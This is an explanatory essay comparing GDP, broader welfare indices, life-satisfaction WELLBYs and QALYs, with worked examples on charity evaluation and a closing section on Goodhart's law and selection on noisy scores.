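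This argument compares two goods for one person, so it doesn't show that a pound does as much good for one buyer as for another. If a rich man pays £200 to have his dog groomed and a poor woman can spend only £5 on medicine she badly needs, the grooming adds 40 times as much to GDP as the medicine. If she has no money, her need has no effect on GDP. Time trade-off interviews avoid this problem, because every respondent has the same ten years to trade.

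Prices are also a poor measure of the total benefit of something cheap. A vaccine that saves a child's life may add only £10 to GDP, though the parents would have paid everything they had. Free digital services are an extreme case. The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP's *Counting What Counts* (2026) notes that measures based on market transactions capture them poorly.

### Omissions and repairs

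GDP leaves out most unpaid work. Suppose two neighbours each look after their own children. If they start looking after each other's children instead, and each pays the other £20,000 a year, GDP rises by £40,000, although the children get roughly the same care. GDP also leaves out leisure, so if everyone started working on Saturdays, it would include the extra output but not the lost free time. It also doesn't depend on who gets the income, so moving £1,000 from a millionaire to a cleaner leaves GDP unchanged unless one of them then works or spends differently.

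When a country cuts down a forest, its GDP includes the timber but doesn't subtract the value of the lost trees. The UN group gives the example of Eastern Africa, where median GDP per person rose from $509 to $846 while an index of how much of the original biodiversity survives fell from 73% to 68%.

GDP also includes spending that only repairs damage. Rebuilding houses after a flood counts, but statisticians don't deduct the destroyed houses. If a factory pollutes a river and the residents buy bottled water, both the factory's output and the water count. O'Connor (2026), in *The Easterlin Paradox*, describes a theory of "defensive growth" in which growth harms the environment and people's relationships, people become less happy, and their unhappiness stimulates more growth. Some recent studies support part of the theory, since they associate pollution, inequality and distrust with higher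 consumption.

Simon Kuznets, who prepared the first official estimates of US national income, told Congress in 1934 that a nation's welfare can "scarcely be inferred from a measurement of national income", according to the Center for Global Development's *Beyond GDP* (2026). But if people in richer countries also live longer and have more leisure, GDP may still rank countries well by welfare, even though it includes neither lifespan nor leisure.

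### A broader measure to test GDP against

In *Beyond GDP?*, Jones and Klenow (2010) test how well GDP tracks welfare with a measure that combines consumption, leisure, inequality and life expectancy. They imagine a person who will live an entire life in some country without knowing in advance whether they will be rich or poor, or how long they will live. The measure is the fraction of US consumption that would make a life in the United States equally attractive to that person. A value of 0.5 means that living in the country is as good as living in the United States on half of what Americans consume.

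In the simplest version, expected lifetime welfare in country $i$ is life expectancy $e_i$ multiplied by the average welfare of a year, $u_i$:

$$U_i = e_i\,u_i, \qquad u_i = \bar{u} + \log c_i + v(\ell_i) - \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma_i^2$$

Like a QALY, this formula multiplies years by quality, but the quality of a year depends on consumption, leisure and inequality rather than on health. Average consumption $c_i$ enters as a logarithm, like income in the WELLBY calculation. The function $v$ gives the value of leisure $\ell_i$, which here includes unpaid work at home. The last term is a penalty for inequality, where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of log consumption. The constant $\bar{u}$ sets how good it is to be alive at a given level of consumption and leisure, so it serves the same purpose as the neutral point in a WELLBY calculation.

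If $\lambda_i$ is the fraction of US consumption that makes the two lives equally good, then

$$\log \lambda_i = \frac{e_i - e_{US}}{e_{US}}\,u_i + (u_i - u_{US})$$

The first term is the percentage difference in length of life, multiplied by what a year is worth. The second is the difference in how good each year is.

France does much better on this measure than on GDP. In 2005 its GDP per person was 67% of the US figure, and its consumption per person was 60%. But French people lived about 80 years on average, against 77 in the United States, and worked 535 hours a year per person, against 877. Consumption was also more equal: the standard deviation of log consumption was 0.42, against 0.54. In the simple formula, that difference is worth ½ × (0.54² − 0.42²) = 0.06, or about 6% more consumption. In Jones and Klenow's full calculation, which uses household surveys, the gain from equality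 is larger. Longer lives, more leisure and less inequality each add roughly 10 percentage points, which brings France to 92% of the US level.

By contrast, China, like most developing countries in the study, is further behind the United States in welfare than its income suggests, because of shorter lives and greater inequality.

Across the 13 countries with detailed surveys, the median gap between the welfare measure and GDP per person is about 35%, but the correlation between the two is 0.98. This evidence suggests Kuznets was too pessimistic, at least about comparisons between countries.

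The welfare measure can't be treated as ground truth either, because Jones and Klenow apply one set of preferences to everyone and leave out illness, the natural environment, public safety and political freedom. Their formula also assigns so little value to a year of life in the poorest countries that the score barely changes whether people there live for 50 years or 80, which Jones and Klenow say seems extreme. They also report an alternative that measures how much consumption in the poor country would have to rise to match life in the United States. This version values the years lost to shorter lives at the much higher US level, so poor countries fall further behind. The choice between the two versions resembles the dispute over disability and QALYs, since in both cases a low score for someone's quality of life reduces the value assigned to extending that person's life.

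### A correlation of 0.98 and a bad policy

A high correlation across countries is of limited use to someone grading advice. Incomes differ so much between countries that an error of 35% hardly affects the ranking. By the UN group's figures, median GDP per person is more than 50 times as high in Northern America as in Eastern Africa. But a policy typically changes a country's GDP by a few per cent at most, and it can raise GDP by reducing something that GDP omits.

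Suppose a government relaxes its limits on air pollution. GDP and consumption rise by 2%, and life expectancy falls from 80 years to 79. Suppose also that $u$ is 5, meaning that people consider a 1% longer life as good as 5% more consumption. Comparing the country with itself before the change gives

$$\log \lambda = -\frac{1}{80} \times 5 + \log 1.02 \approx -0.043$$

The policy is therefore as bad as cutting everyone's consumption by about 4%, yet a checker based on GDP would approve it. The change in GDP would have the same sign as the change in welfare only if $u$ were below about 1.6.

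If every country adopted the policy, the correlation between GDP and welfare would hardly change, because rich countries would still be far ahead of poor ones on both. A correlation across countries therefore can't show that a proxy is safe to use for choosing policies. Showing that would require evidence about the policies themselves, such as whether the ones that raised GDP also raised welfare.

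### Does growth make people more satisfied?

Life satisfaction provides another test of GDP, and economists have disagreed about the results for half a century. In 1974 Richard Easterlin, the first economist to study data on happiness, noticed that richer people were happier than poorer people at any one time, but that Americans had not become steadily happier as the country grew richer. *The Easterlin Paradox* (Easterlin and O'Connor, 2025) reports relatively flat trends in other growing countries since then. The modern version of the paradox is that people in richer countries are more satisfied with their lives than people in poorer ones, but satisfaction doesn't rise more in countries that grow faster over the long run.

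Social comparison could explain both findings. If people judge their incomes against their neighbours', a rise for one person makes that person happier, but a rise for everyone leaves the comparison unchanged. People may also get used to what they have, or growth may bring congestion, pollution and weaker communities that cancel out its benefits.

O'Connor defends the paradox with data on up to 123 countries. Nigeria's GDP per person was under $1,000 in 1990 and had more than quintupled by 2012, but average life satisfaction fell. Life satisfaction in India stagnated despite similarly strong growth. Even by Easterlin and O'Connor's largest estimate, an extra percentage point of annual growth would take about 100 years to raise average happiness by one point.

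That is a larger effect than it sounds, because growing one percentage point faster for a century makes a country about 2.7 times as rich as it would otherwise have been. *The Easterlin Paradox at 50* (2026), which uses Gallup surveys from more than 150 countries, finds that an individual whose income is 2.7 times higher is only about 0.4 points more satisfied, other things equal. The largest long-run estimate is therefore bigger than the undisputed effect of a person's own income. O'Connor's better argument is that the estimates for rich and for less-developed countries were both statistically insignificant. They are consistent with no effect, but they don't rule out a worthwhile one.

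The time period also matters. *The Easterlin Paradox at 50* covers 2009 to 2019 and acknowledges that ten years is short for studying long-term trends. O'Connor regards this as a serious weakness, because satisfaction falls in recessions and recovers afterwards. A study that covers mainly the recovery will find that growth and satisfaction rise together, even if neither the boom nor the slump has a lasting effect on satisfaction. For the same reason, Easterlin and O'Connor analysed 13 formerly communist countries separately, since their surveys began only after the collapse. The Economics Observatory explains that economic development still matters a great deal for happiness in low-income countries, while in wealthier ones any effect of income works largely through social factors.

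Other critics question the satisfaction scores. Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, argue that people reinterpret the scale as the world improves. A 10 stands for the best possible life, which was better in 2008 than in 1959. Suppose a woman rated her life 7 five years ago and rates it 7 today, but now says that five years ago it was a 6. If she remembers correctly and now rates more strictly, her life has improved by one point on today's scale. Prati and Senik use gaps like this, allowing for memory errors, to rebuild the American satisfaction series from 1959 to 2008. The corrected series rises roughly in line with GDP per person, though how closely depends on what they assume about how people adjust the scale.

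*The shrinking arguments for degrowth* (*Financial Times*, 2026) uses such findings to argue against the view that growth stops improving wellbeing once a country is rich enough. But Prati and Senik point out that the same data fit the opposite explanation, in which the woman feels just as she did before and only thinks she was worse off because she remembers a smaller flat. No study has yet conclusively shown which explanation is right. Prati and Senik also report that the corrected scores fit events in people's lives better, but this doesn't settle the question, because the fit would also improve if people reconstructed their past feelings from their circumstances.

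Ukraine provides more persuasive evidence that people adjust the scale. Average reported satisfaction there was the same in 2023 as in 2018, despite the Russian invasion. It is hard to believe that the war didn't affect how Ukrainians felt about their lives, and the corrected scores show a large fall. Prati and Senik's earlier test with German data suggests that large changes in how people use the scale are uncommon in ordinary times, but they may occur during a war or build up slowly over 50 years. Slow drift can't explain everything, though, since O'Connor finds that reported happiness rose over long periods in most countries, by very different amounts.

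The two broader measures therefore correct GDP growth in opposite directions. Jones and Klenow estimate that welfare grew by 3.1% a year between the 1980s and the mid-2000s while income grew by 2.1%, mainly because people lived longer. Satisfaction scores suggest that growth brought people little or nothing. The measures differ partly because average satisfaction in a survey does not count extra years of life. If a country's residents live ten years longer at the same score of 7, the average remains 7, whereas a WELLBY total would include those years.

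For someone choosing a policy, the kind of growth may matter more than whether growth helps on average. O'Connor cites research in which growth was more likely to accompany rising satisfaction where inequality was stable or falling and people continued to trust one another. A GDP score for a policy measures neither inequality nor trust.

### The UN's 31 indicators

Governments have asked the United Nations for measures to use alongside GDP. In May 2025 the secretary-general appointed a group of experts, chaired by the economists Kaushik Basu and Nora Lustig. A year later the group proposed a dashboard of 31 indicators. Nearly half come from the Sustainable Development Goals, the targets that UN members adopted for 2030, which means many countries already collect the data for them.

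The list includes much of what GDP omits. It has indicators for time spent on unpaid domestic and care work, the share of wealth held by the richest 1%, greenhouse gas emissions and the condition of natural assets. It also covers healthy life expectancy, life satisfaction, murders, loneliness and air pollution. The group wants countries to publish these figures alongside GDP, which it still calls indispensable for measuring economic activity. One weakness of the list is that several of the indicators are two to four years late on average, while GDP comes out every quarter.

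Member states broadly welcomed the proposal but have not adopted it. According to the United Nations (2026), the organisers circulated a paper in September that drew on more than 160 submissions, and opinions remained divided, with some favouring no headline number, others a few, and others a single index. Talks resumed on 10 November under Spain and Malaysia and are meant to lead to negotiations on a General Assembly resolution. Tsuyuki-Tomlinson (2026), in *Towards A New Compass of Progress*, expects that the process may take years.

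The experts could not agree on a headline number either. Without one, the dashboard can't show which of two policies is better unless one of them does at least as well on every indicator, which will be rare with 31 indicators. If each policy were equally likely to do better on each indicator, independently of the others, the chance that one policy would do better on all 31 is about one in a billion. Real indicators often move together and many policies affect only a few of them, but even with five independent indicators the chance is 1 in 16.

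### Dashboard or index

An index solves this by giving each indicator a weight. Suppose a region can afford one of two plans:

| | Change in household income | Change in healthy life expectancy |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial park | +3% | 0 |
| Clinics | +1% | +0.5% |

The dashboard does not determine which plan is better. If $w$ is the number of percentage points of income that a 1% longer healthy life is worth, the industrial park scores 3 and the clinics score $1 + 0.5w$. The plans tie at $w = 4$, and the clinics score higher only if $w$ is above 4.

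The UN group describes several ways to choose weights. Analysts can derive them from statistical patterns, for example by giving more weight to indicators that vary together. But a correlation between two indicators doesn't show how much either matters, so this method only hides the value judgment. The UN's Human Development Index puts income, health and education on common scales and weights them equally. Equal weights are easy to explain, but their effect depends on the scales. An extra year of life expectancy raises the health score by 1/65 if the scale runs from 20 to 85 years, but by 1/35, almost twice as much, if it runs from 50 to 85.

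Panels of experts or members of the public can also set the weights, though their answers will depend on who takes part and how the question is framed. The remaining option is to base the weights on people's preferences, using either choices and surveys or statistical estimates of how much each indicator affects life satisfaction. Those estimates have the same uncertainty about effect sizes that makes WELLBYs fragile.

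The group explored two headline numbers. The first adjusts household income for how far a country's inequality is above or below a fixed reference level. The second also lowers the score if the country falls short of a benchmark, such as the world median, on health, environmental quality or other dimensions. The second would work better for summarizing a country's progress than for grading advice. If a country were already above the benchmark for life expectancy, a policy that helped people live longer wouldn't change the score unless it also affected something else in the index.

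The EQ-5D questionnaire is also a dashboard, with five indicators that the value set combines into an index. Jones and Klenow's measure is an index too, and its weights follow from their assumptions about preferences. GDP's weights are market prices, so in practice nobody has to justify them.

An analyst who uses an index can show how much the result depends on the weights. For the industrial park and the clinics, the analyst could report the tipping point of 4 along with the score. People who disagree about the exact weight may still agree that it is above 4, and then they don't need to settle the exact number. If some put the weight above 4 and others put it below, they can see that this is the disagreement they need to resolve.

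## The same decision scored three ways

QALYs, life satisfaction and GDP all leave things out, but this would matter less if they usually ranked policies in the same order. Checkers that track the same truth should mostly agree, as the independent programs did on the Riemann proof. Scoring a single decision with all three metrics is one way to test whether they agree.

Suppose a regional government can afford one of three equally expensive programmes. The example is fictional. Programme A treats a chronic disease and gives patients 40 extra years of life in total, which they live at a health weight of 0.6 and a life satisfaction of 6. Programme B provides therapy to 200 people with depression, raising their health weight by 0.08 and their satisfaction by 0.7 points for a year. Programme C gives grants to local firms. It adds £1.3 million of output, more than either of the others, and because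 a few unemployed people find work, it also produces 1 QALY and 30 WELLBYs. If $n$ is the neutral point, the scores without discounting are:

| Programme | QALYs | WELLBYs | Added output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: longer lives | 40 × 0.6 = 24 | 40 × (6 − n) | Under £1.3 million |
| B: therapy | 200 × 0.08 = 16 | 200 × 0.7 = 140 | Under £1.3 million |
| C: grants to firms | 1 | 30 | £1.3 million |

Programme A comes first by QALYs and programme C by GDP. By WELLBYs, the winner depends on the neutral point, $n$. B's total doesn't depend on $n$, because a rise from 4 to 4.7 is always 0.7 points. But an extra year of life at 6 is worth 6 − $n$ points, so A and B tie when 40 × (6 − $n$) = 140, at $n$ = 2.5. With the Treasury economists' neutral point of 1, A wins by 200 to 140. With a neutral point of 3, A loses by 120 to 140. Converting WELLBYs into pounds wouldn't change the ranking, since it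 would multiply both totals by the same amount.

QALYs have a neutral point too, but the time trade-off interviews fix it at being dead. The life satisfaction question doesn't mention death.

### Where a life stops being good

A bigger life satisfaction survey would not reveal the neutral point $n$, because nothing on the scale marks where a life stops being good for the person living it. Evidence about what raises or lowers satisfaction doesn't help either, because $n$ cancels out when an analyst subtracts one level from another.

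Researchers can ask about the neutral point separately, but the answer depends heavily on the question. The Happier Lives Institute's *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes* (2026) collects eight estimates. The last column below applies each to programme A, which needs more than 140 WELLBYs to beat programme B.

| What respondents judged | Neutral point | Respondents | WELLBYs from A |
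|---|---|---|---|
| When life is worse than dying | 0.56 | 70, Ghana and Kenya | 218 |
| When life is no longer worth living | 1.26 | 79, UK | 190 |
| Trade-offs between length and quality of life | 2.00 | 75, UK | 160 |
| Policies that save people from dying | 2.39 | 1,800, Brazil, China and UK | 144 |
| When they would rather be alive than dead | 2.49 | 35, probably UK | 140.4 |
| Policies that save people from non-existence | 2.54 | 1,800, Brazil, China and UK | 138 |
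| Where satisfaction and dissatisfaction balance | 5.30 | 128, UK | 28 |
| When an extra year is minimally acceptable | 6.05 | 101, probably UK | −2 |

The estimates average 2.82, which gives A 127 WELLBYs, so B ranks first. Leaving out the two highest estimates, because they seem to measure something different, lowers the average to 1.87 and puts A first with 165. Weighting the estimates by sample size gives 2.58, but nearly nine tenths of the weight comes from one survey that appears twice in the table.

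Better surveys would reduce the noise, but researchers would still have to choose which question to ask. In *Can we trust wellbeing surveys?*, a pilot study by the Happier Lives Institute, respondents on average placed the "neither satisfied nor dissatisfied" point at 5.3 and the point of indifference between life and death at 1.3. These answers are compatible, because someone can be dissatisfied with life and still much prefer it to being dead.

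The choice between the two answers depends on what makes a life go well. According to the Happier Lives Institute, a hedonist would look for the point where a person is neither happy nor unhappy, which is probably the middle of a happiness scale. If wellbeing is instead a person's own judgment of their life, each person may have to say for themselves when life is worth continuing. The institute also suggests that the two views might be compatible, since people may expect to be neither happy nor unhappy at a life satisfaction of about 2.

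Neutral points of 5 and 0 are both hard to accept. Average satisfaction in Rwanda is around 3, so a neutral point of 5 implies that saving a typical Rwandan's life harms that person. A neutral point of 0 implies that no life can be bad, even one of constant agony, because nobody can report less than 0. A figure in between is more plausible, but these arguments don't settle the choice between 2 and 3, which favour different programmes.

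### Malaria nets or therapy

Donors face the same choice when they decide between the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes insecticide-treated nets, and StrongMinds, which offers group therapy for depression in African countries. *The elephant in the bednet* (Plant, McGuire and Dupret, 2022), a report for the Happier Lives Institute, compared the two charities.

They assumed that it costs $3,000 to prevent a death from malaria and that the person saved gains 50 years at an average satisfaction of 4.95. Nets also spare families grief and raise later incomes, which adds about 7 WELLBYs for every $1,000 spent. The total per $1,000 is therefore

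$$W_{\text{nets}} \approx \frac{50\,(4.95-n)}{3}+7$$

With a neutral point of 0, nets produce 90 WELLBYs per $1,000 and therapy produces 77. The two tie at a neutral point of about 0.75. With a neutral point of 5, nets produce only about 6, all from preventing grief and raising income, because each added year of life counts as slightly bad.

The formula also assumes that a death is as bad as the loss of all the wellbeing the person would otherwise have had. This view, called deprivationism, makes it most important to save the youngest, who lose the most years. One difficulty is deciding when death starts to be bad. If it starts at birth, ending a life just before birth takes nothing from the child.

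The time-relative interest account avoids a sharp line by making the loss from death also depend on how psychologically connected a person is to their future self. A baby has little connection to the adult it would become. Plant and colleagues calculate that saving a five-year-old who would live another 65 years is worth 65 good years if full connection comes at age five, but only 12 if it comes at 25. This discount makes a large difference for nets because 58% of people who die of malaria are under five. With a neutral point of 0, the total for nets falls from 90 to 56 or 41 WELLBYs per $1,000, depending on the age of full connection, so therapy scores higher wherever the neutral point lies.

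This account has an awkward consequence of its own. It implies that a pregnant woman does little wrong if she takes a drug that treats her illness but causes severe birth defects, because the foetus has only a weak interest in its future. Most people would say the harm to the child matters a great deal, however weak that interest was when she took the drug.

Epicureans go further, holding that death is not bad for the person who dies, because nothing can be bad for someone who no longer exists. On their view, nets score about 6 at every neutral point. Few people accept the strong form of this view, which implies that a painless murder does not harm the victim.

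A QALY score depends on an assumption about how bad death is. Programme A's 24 QALYs count every added year in full. If the patients were infants and their added years counted for less than two thirds of their full value, A would score below programme B's 16 QALYs.

### How much does the therapy help?

The nets comparison also involves a factual dispute. Cohen, a researcher at the charity evaluator GiveWell, which recommends the nets, estimated that the therapy produces 17 WELLBYs per $1,000 rather than 77, and that the nets produce 70. That makes the therapy about 25% as cost-effective as the nets, with a plausible range of 5% to 80%.

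Cohen reduced the estimated benefit for six reasons. Programmes often work less well outside trials, participants may say what they think the researchers want to hear, and journals are more likely to publish positive results. The benefits may also fade sooner than the institute assumed. The other two reasons concern converting depression scores to life satisfaction, which most of the studies had not measured. Each discount multiplies the benefit by between 0.75 and 0.9, and together they multiply it by about 0.29. Cohen describes the adjustments as subjective, so the lower estimate is no more reliable than the higher one.

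The institute had also assumed that each person in a participant's household gained 53% as much as the participant. The figure came from three studies of unusual families, such as mothers of children with psychiatric illness, whose children might benefit more than most from a parent's recovery. In one of the studies, the relatives' depression had got worse. Correcting the error about this study lowered the figure to 38%, and Cohen guessed 15%.

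Cohen also found it counterintuitive that, on the institute's figures, a donor should provide therapy to 20 people rather than prevent a child's death. This is a reasonable ground for suspicion, but it uses intuition to correct a metric that the institute proposed as an improvement on intuition. The comparison relied on deprivationism and a neutral point of 0.5, both of which favour saving lives.

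How much the neutral point matters depends on which estimate of therapy's effect is right. If therapy produces 77 WELLBYs per $1,000, it beats nets at any neutral point above about 0.75. If it produces 17, the formula for nets gives a tie at about 4.3, with nets ahead below that, so a donor could be quite unsure about the neutral point and still choose nets.

The Happier Lives Institute has since lowered its estimate for StrongMinds. Its *Charity evaluations* puts the charity at 40 WELLBYs per $1,000, based on a benefit of 1.80 WELLBYs per person at a cost of about $45. It puts Friendship Bench, which offers one-to-one therapy in Zimbabwe, at 49, and GiveDirectly, which gives cash to very poor people, at 7.6. It rates the quality of the evidence for both therapy charities as low to moderate. With StrongMinds at 40 and the 2022 figures for nets, StrongMinds and nets now tie at a neutral point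 of about 3.

The estimate could rise again. The Happier Lives Institute (2025) reports that StrongMinds spent $23 per person in 2024 and expected to cut that to $20, which would bring the score to 90. This assumes that the cheaper therapy works just as well. StrongMinds now delivers it entirely through partners such as health workers and teachers. The institute calls the lack of a relevant randomised trial a core uncertainty, and StrongMinds is raising money for one.

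The figures for nets have also changed. In *Our 2025 evaluations of evaluators* (2025), Giving What We Can, which advises donors, applied assumptions from one of the Happier Lives Institute's newer evaluations to the institute's estimate for nets. Nets then came out about level with the institute's top charities, though with great uncertainty. The institute replied that the case that malaria prevention improves lives as well as saving them may remain speculative until there is more direct evidence on wellbeing. Giving What We Can also noted low attendance at Friendship Bench and monitoring data that suggested smaller effects than the academic studies. It decided not to rely on the institute's recommendations yet, but called the decision unusually difficult.

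### Public preferences and patients' satisfaction

QALYs and WELLBYs can also disagree about treatments that don't extend life, where the neutral point makes no difference. A fourth fictional programme helps 200 people to walk more easily, which raises their health weight by 0.1 and their life satisfaction by 0.3 points for a year. It produces 20 QALYs and 60 WELLBYs. Therapy produces 16 QALYs and 140 WELLBYs, so the new programme ranks above it by QALYs but below it by WELLBYs.

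Research suggests that real treatments could show the same pattern. In *Using Happiness to Value Health*, Dolan (2011) used British and American surveys to estimate how strongly different health problems are linked to lower happiness, including life satisfaction, and compared the results with weights based on public preferences. Happiness was linked most strongly to mental health and vitality, and less strongly to physical functioning and pain. But when people say how much life they would give up or risk for better health, they give physical functioning and pain as much weight as mental health, and sometimes more.

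Later studies of patients found a similar pattern. In *Moving beyond global scores*, a study of people with mental disorders, life satisfaction correlated at −0.60 with anxiety or depression, but only weakly with problems with mobility or self-care. *Patients' subjective well-being* found that, of the five EQ-5D questions, the one on anxiety or depression had the strongest link to life satisfaction. Mobility had a weaker link, and pain had no statistically significant one.

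Dolan attributes the mismatch to attention. Someone who imagines walking with a cane thinks about the cane, but someone who has used one for years mostly thinks about other things. Depression is different because it affects the thoughts themselves. People also adapt to physical disability, though the Happier Lives Institute cites research showing that they adapt less when it is severe.

If Dolan is right, QALY weights based on public preferences give too little priority to mental illness. The UK's 2026 value set narrows this gap by giving anxiety and depression relatively more weight. But correlations between health and satisfaction don't prove that one causes the other. A person with a gloomy temperament may report both more depression and lower satisfaction, which would make depression look worse than it is. In some analyses of British survey data, the measures rank mental and physical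 conditions similarly.

The mismatch between preferences and satisfaction may come from the questionnaire rather than from the public's preferences. *Can multi-attribute utility instruments adequately account for subjective well-being?* (2015) examines whether health questionnaires fail to track satisfaction because they omit the parts of health that determine it. *Subjective wellbeing versus utility* reports that the EQ-5D was among the worst at explaining people's wellbeing, while the AQoL-8D, which is longer and has more psychological and social questions, explained it fully. On this evidence, preferences and satisfaction could agree if interviewers described health states more completely. However, the AQoL-8D includes questions about happiness, so some of the agreement comes from asking people nearly the same thing twice.

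The most serious conflicts are over health states that the public considers worse than being dead. Plant and colleagues cite a study of elderly Swedes in which 1.8% were in states with negative QALY weights, of whom 45% said they were happy or fairly happy. By QALYs, keeping anyone in these states alive would count as a harm, which is very hard to defend for someone who is happy and wants to live. The other 55% said they were not happy, but that doesn't show they would rather be dead.

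### Three different winners

If the neutral point is between 2.5 and 5, each metric ranks a different programme first. Either at least two of the metrics rank the wrong programme first, or they measure different goods and the government has to decide how much each good matters.

A majority vote among the metrics would not solve this. With a neutral point of 1, programme A wins on two of the three, but both results depend on the same estimate of 40 extra years of life. If the treatment adds only 20 years, A falls to 12 QALYs and 100 WELLBYs, behind B on both. The vote also depends on which metrics the government includes, so adding a second measure of economic output would give programme C another vote.

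Better evidence would reduce some disagreements. A large trial of StrongMinds could show whether its therapy is worth closer to 17 or 77 WELLBYs per $1,000, but it would not settle the disagreement about how bad it is for an infant to die.

To tell an error from a difference in values, one can ask whether people would change their answers if they knew the facts. Suppose a woman says she would give up two of ten years of life to avoid needing a cane, then learns that people who use canes are almost as satisfied as she is. If she changes her mind, her first answer overstated how bad it is to need a cane, and the satisfaction data corrected it. But she may still be willing to give up the two years because she wants to climb mountains, even if she would be just as satisfied without climbing. In that case her answer and the satisfaction score measure different things, so neither can be used to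 correct the other.

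## What happens to a welfare score when people optimize for it

Nobody stood to gain from the figures for programmes A, B and C. But if a government always funded the highest-scoring programme, the people running the programmes would have a reason to raise their scores, and the easiest ways to do that may not help anyone. Goodhart's law describes this problem.

In the early 1970s, the Bank of England tried to control the money supply using a stable relationship it had found in past data between interest rates, incomes and the amount of money people held. The relationship broke down. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank, concluded in 1975 that such a regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). The more familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it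 ceases to be a good measure", is from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways a score can fail when people optimize for it. People who choose by the score may select for errors in it, leave the range in which it was accurate, or change something that accompanies what they want but doesn't cause it. Other people may also game the score.

### Picking the best of 1,000

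Selecting for errors requires no dishonesty. Suppose a donor has estimates of how many WELLBYs 1,000 charities produce per $1,000 and gives to the one with the highest estimate. The true effects average 20, with a standard deviation of 10. Each estimate also contains a random error with a standard deviation of 10, and both the effects and the errors follow bell curves. If $V$ is a charity's true effect, $M$ is its estimate and $\mu$ is the average, then

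$$E[V \mid M] = \mu + \frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_E^2}\,(M-\mu)$$

where $\sigma_V$ and $\sigma_E$ are the standard deviations of the true effects and the errors. They are equal here, so on average only half of a charity's lead over the others is real.

The highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. The estimates have a standard deviation of about 14, which is larger than that of the true effects, so the top estimate is around 66. The charity with that estimate has an expected true effect of 43, which is 2.3 standard deviations above the average true effect. The charity with the largest true effect produces about 52.

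| Charities compared | Top estimate | True effect of the chosen charity | True effect of the best charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 42 | 31 | 35 |
| 1,000 | 66 | 43 | 52 |
| 1,000,000 | 89 | 54 | 69 |

A longer search still finds better charities, but their scores overstate their effects by more. In general, if $\rho$ is the correlation between score and true value, a share $\rho^2$ of the gain in score is real and the rest is noise (*Photons = Tokens*, 2026). According to the paper, the real part also grows more slowly than the noise, but this is true only if $\rho^2$ is below one half. In the charity example, the two grow equally fast.

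If all the estimates are equally noisy, choosing the highest is the donor's best option. The donor can go wrong when comparing noisy estimates with reliable ones. Suppose large trials have shown that another charity produces 50 WELLBYs per $1,000. The donor would reject it in favor of the charity with an estimate of 66, and on average lose 7 WELLBYs for every $1,000.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as the easiest form of Goodhart's law to counter, because Bayes' rule shows how far to pull each estimate back towards the average. Cohen's discounts to the figures for StrongMinds were an informal version of this correction. But the correction requires knowing how noisy each estimate is, and even with it the donor still can't know which charity is actually best.

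### Overwork, motorways and drug trials

A score can also be accurate over the usual range and fail beyond it. Suppose people have 100 waking hours a week, output is proportional to the hours they work, and their welfare is the hours they work multiplied by the hours they have left. At 20 hours of work, welfare is 20 × 80 = 1,600, and at 40 hours it is 2,400. An economist who studied only countries in this range would find that output and welfare rise together. But welfare peaks at 50 hours, and at 80 hours it is back to 1,600. A government that maximized output would have people work all 100 hours, which would reduce their welfare to zero.

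The measuring instrument can also fail. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low in winds stronger than they were designed for. A life satisfaction scale has a similar limit, because someone who already answers 10 can't report an improvement.

Confusing a correlate with a cause leads to a different mistake. People in countries with high GDP tend to live longer, partly because competent governments help raise both GDP and life expectancy. If a government borrows money to build a motorway that nobody needs, GDP rises because construction counts as output, but the government does not become more competent and its citizens do not live longer.

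Gaming a score requires a second party with its own goals. The treatment in the earlier example costs £60,000 more than current care and raises a patient's health weight by 0.2. If the trial lasted two years, someone has to estimate how long the benefit lasts. Ten years gives 2 QALYs at £30,000 per QALY, while five years gives 1 QALY at £60,000 per QALY. A company that knows the health service will pay up to £35,000 per QALY has an incentive to look for arguments for ten years, and it can do so without falsifying anything.

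### Rare large errors

In the charity example, selecting more strictly always helped because errors that follow a bell curve are almost never huge. Suppose instead that true effects are spread evenly between 0 and 10, and that estimates are nearly exact except for one in 1,000. Each of those exceptions contains a blunder, such as a misplaced decimal point, that adds between 100 and 10,000. If a donor compares ten charities, probably none of the estimates will contain a blunder, and the charity with the highest estimate will have a true effect of about 9. A donor who compares 10,000 charities will have about ten estimates with blunders and will choose the charity with the largest one. Its true effect will be 5 on average, the same as for a charity picked at random.

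El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, treat a score as the true goal plus an independent error and prove what happens as someone selects a smaller and smaller fraction of the highest-scoring options. When the goal has an upper limit and large errors become rarer at an exponential rate, stricter selection eventually stops helping, which they call the weak form of Goodhart's law. When the errors follow a power law, which makes huge errors much more common, the expected true value rises at first and then falls, which they call the strong form.

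In the strong form, the options with the highest scores tend to be worse than others near the top. A bad option needs a larger error than a good one to pass a high cutoff, and if errors follow a power law, those that exceed a higher threshold also tend to exceed it by more.

Even so, the expected true value only falls back to the average. As long as errors are independent of true values, selecting by score can't do worse than choosing at random, because a better option is always at least as likely to pass any cutoff. Selection does serious harm only when errors favour bad options. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case where the expected true value falls without limit, even though the errors average zero at every level of true value.

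They also give a rule of thumb for how selective one can safely be when large errors are common. If $\rho$ is the correlation between score and goal, the smallest safe fraction is roughly

$$\alpha = \sqrt{\frac{1}{\rho^2}-1}$$

Jones and Klenow found a correlation of 0.98 between GDP and their welfare measure, which gives an $\alpha$ of about 0.2. GDP could then be used to pick out the top fifth of options, but no smaller group. If the errors followed a bell curve, the same correlation would remain useful down to about the top one in 180,000. The limit depends on how often the score is badly wrong, which can't be determined from a correlation across a handful of countries.

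The results can support using metrics too. If true values also vary extremely, and large errors are rarer than large differences in true value, the options with the highest scores really are the best. A donor who believes a few charities do hundreds of times more good than the rest has a strong reason to rank them by a metric.

In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the assumption that errors are independent of the goal. The conclusion barely changes if true values and errors follow bell curves. The goal keeps improving as the score rises, provided that true values vary more than errors do, though the correlation between goal and score fades among the top options. They call this case benign. But in an example where large errors are more likely for worse options, the expected true value falls to the lowest possible level as the cutoff score rises.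 Welfare scores may well have this feature, since the people running a failing programme have the most reason to hide its results.

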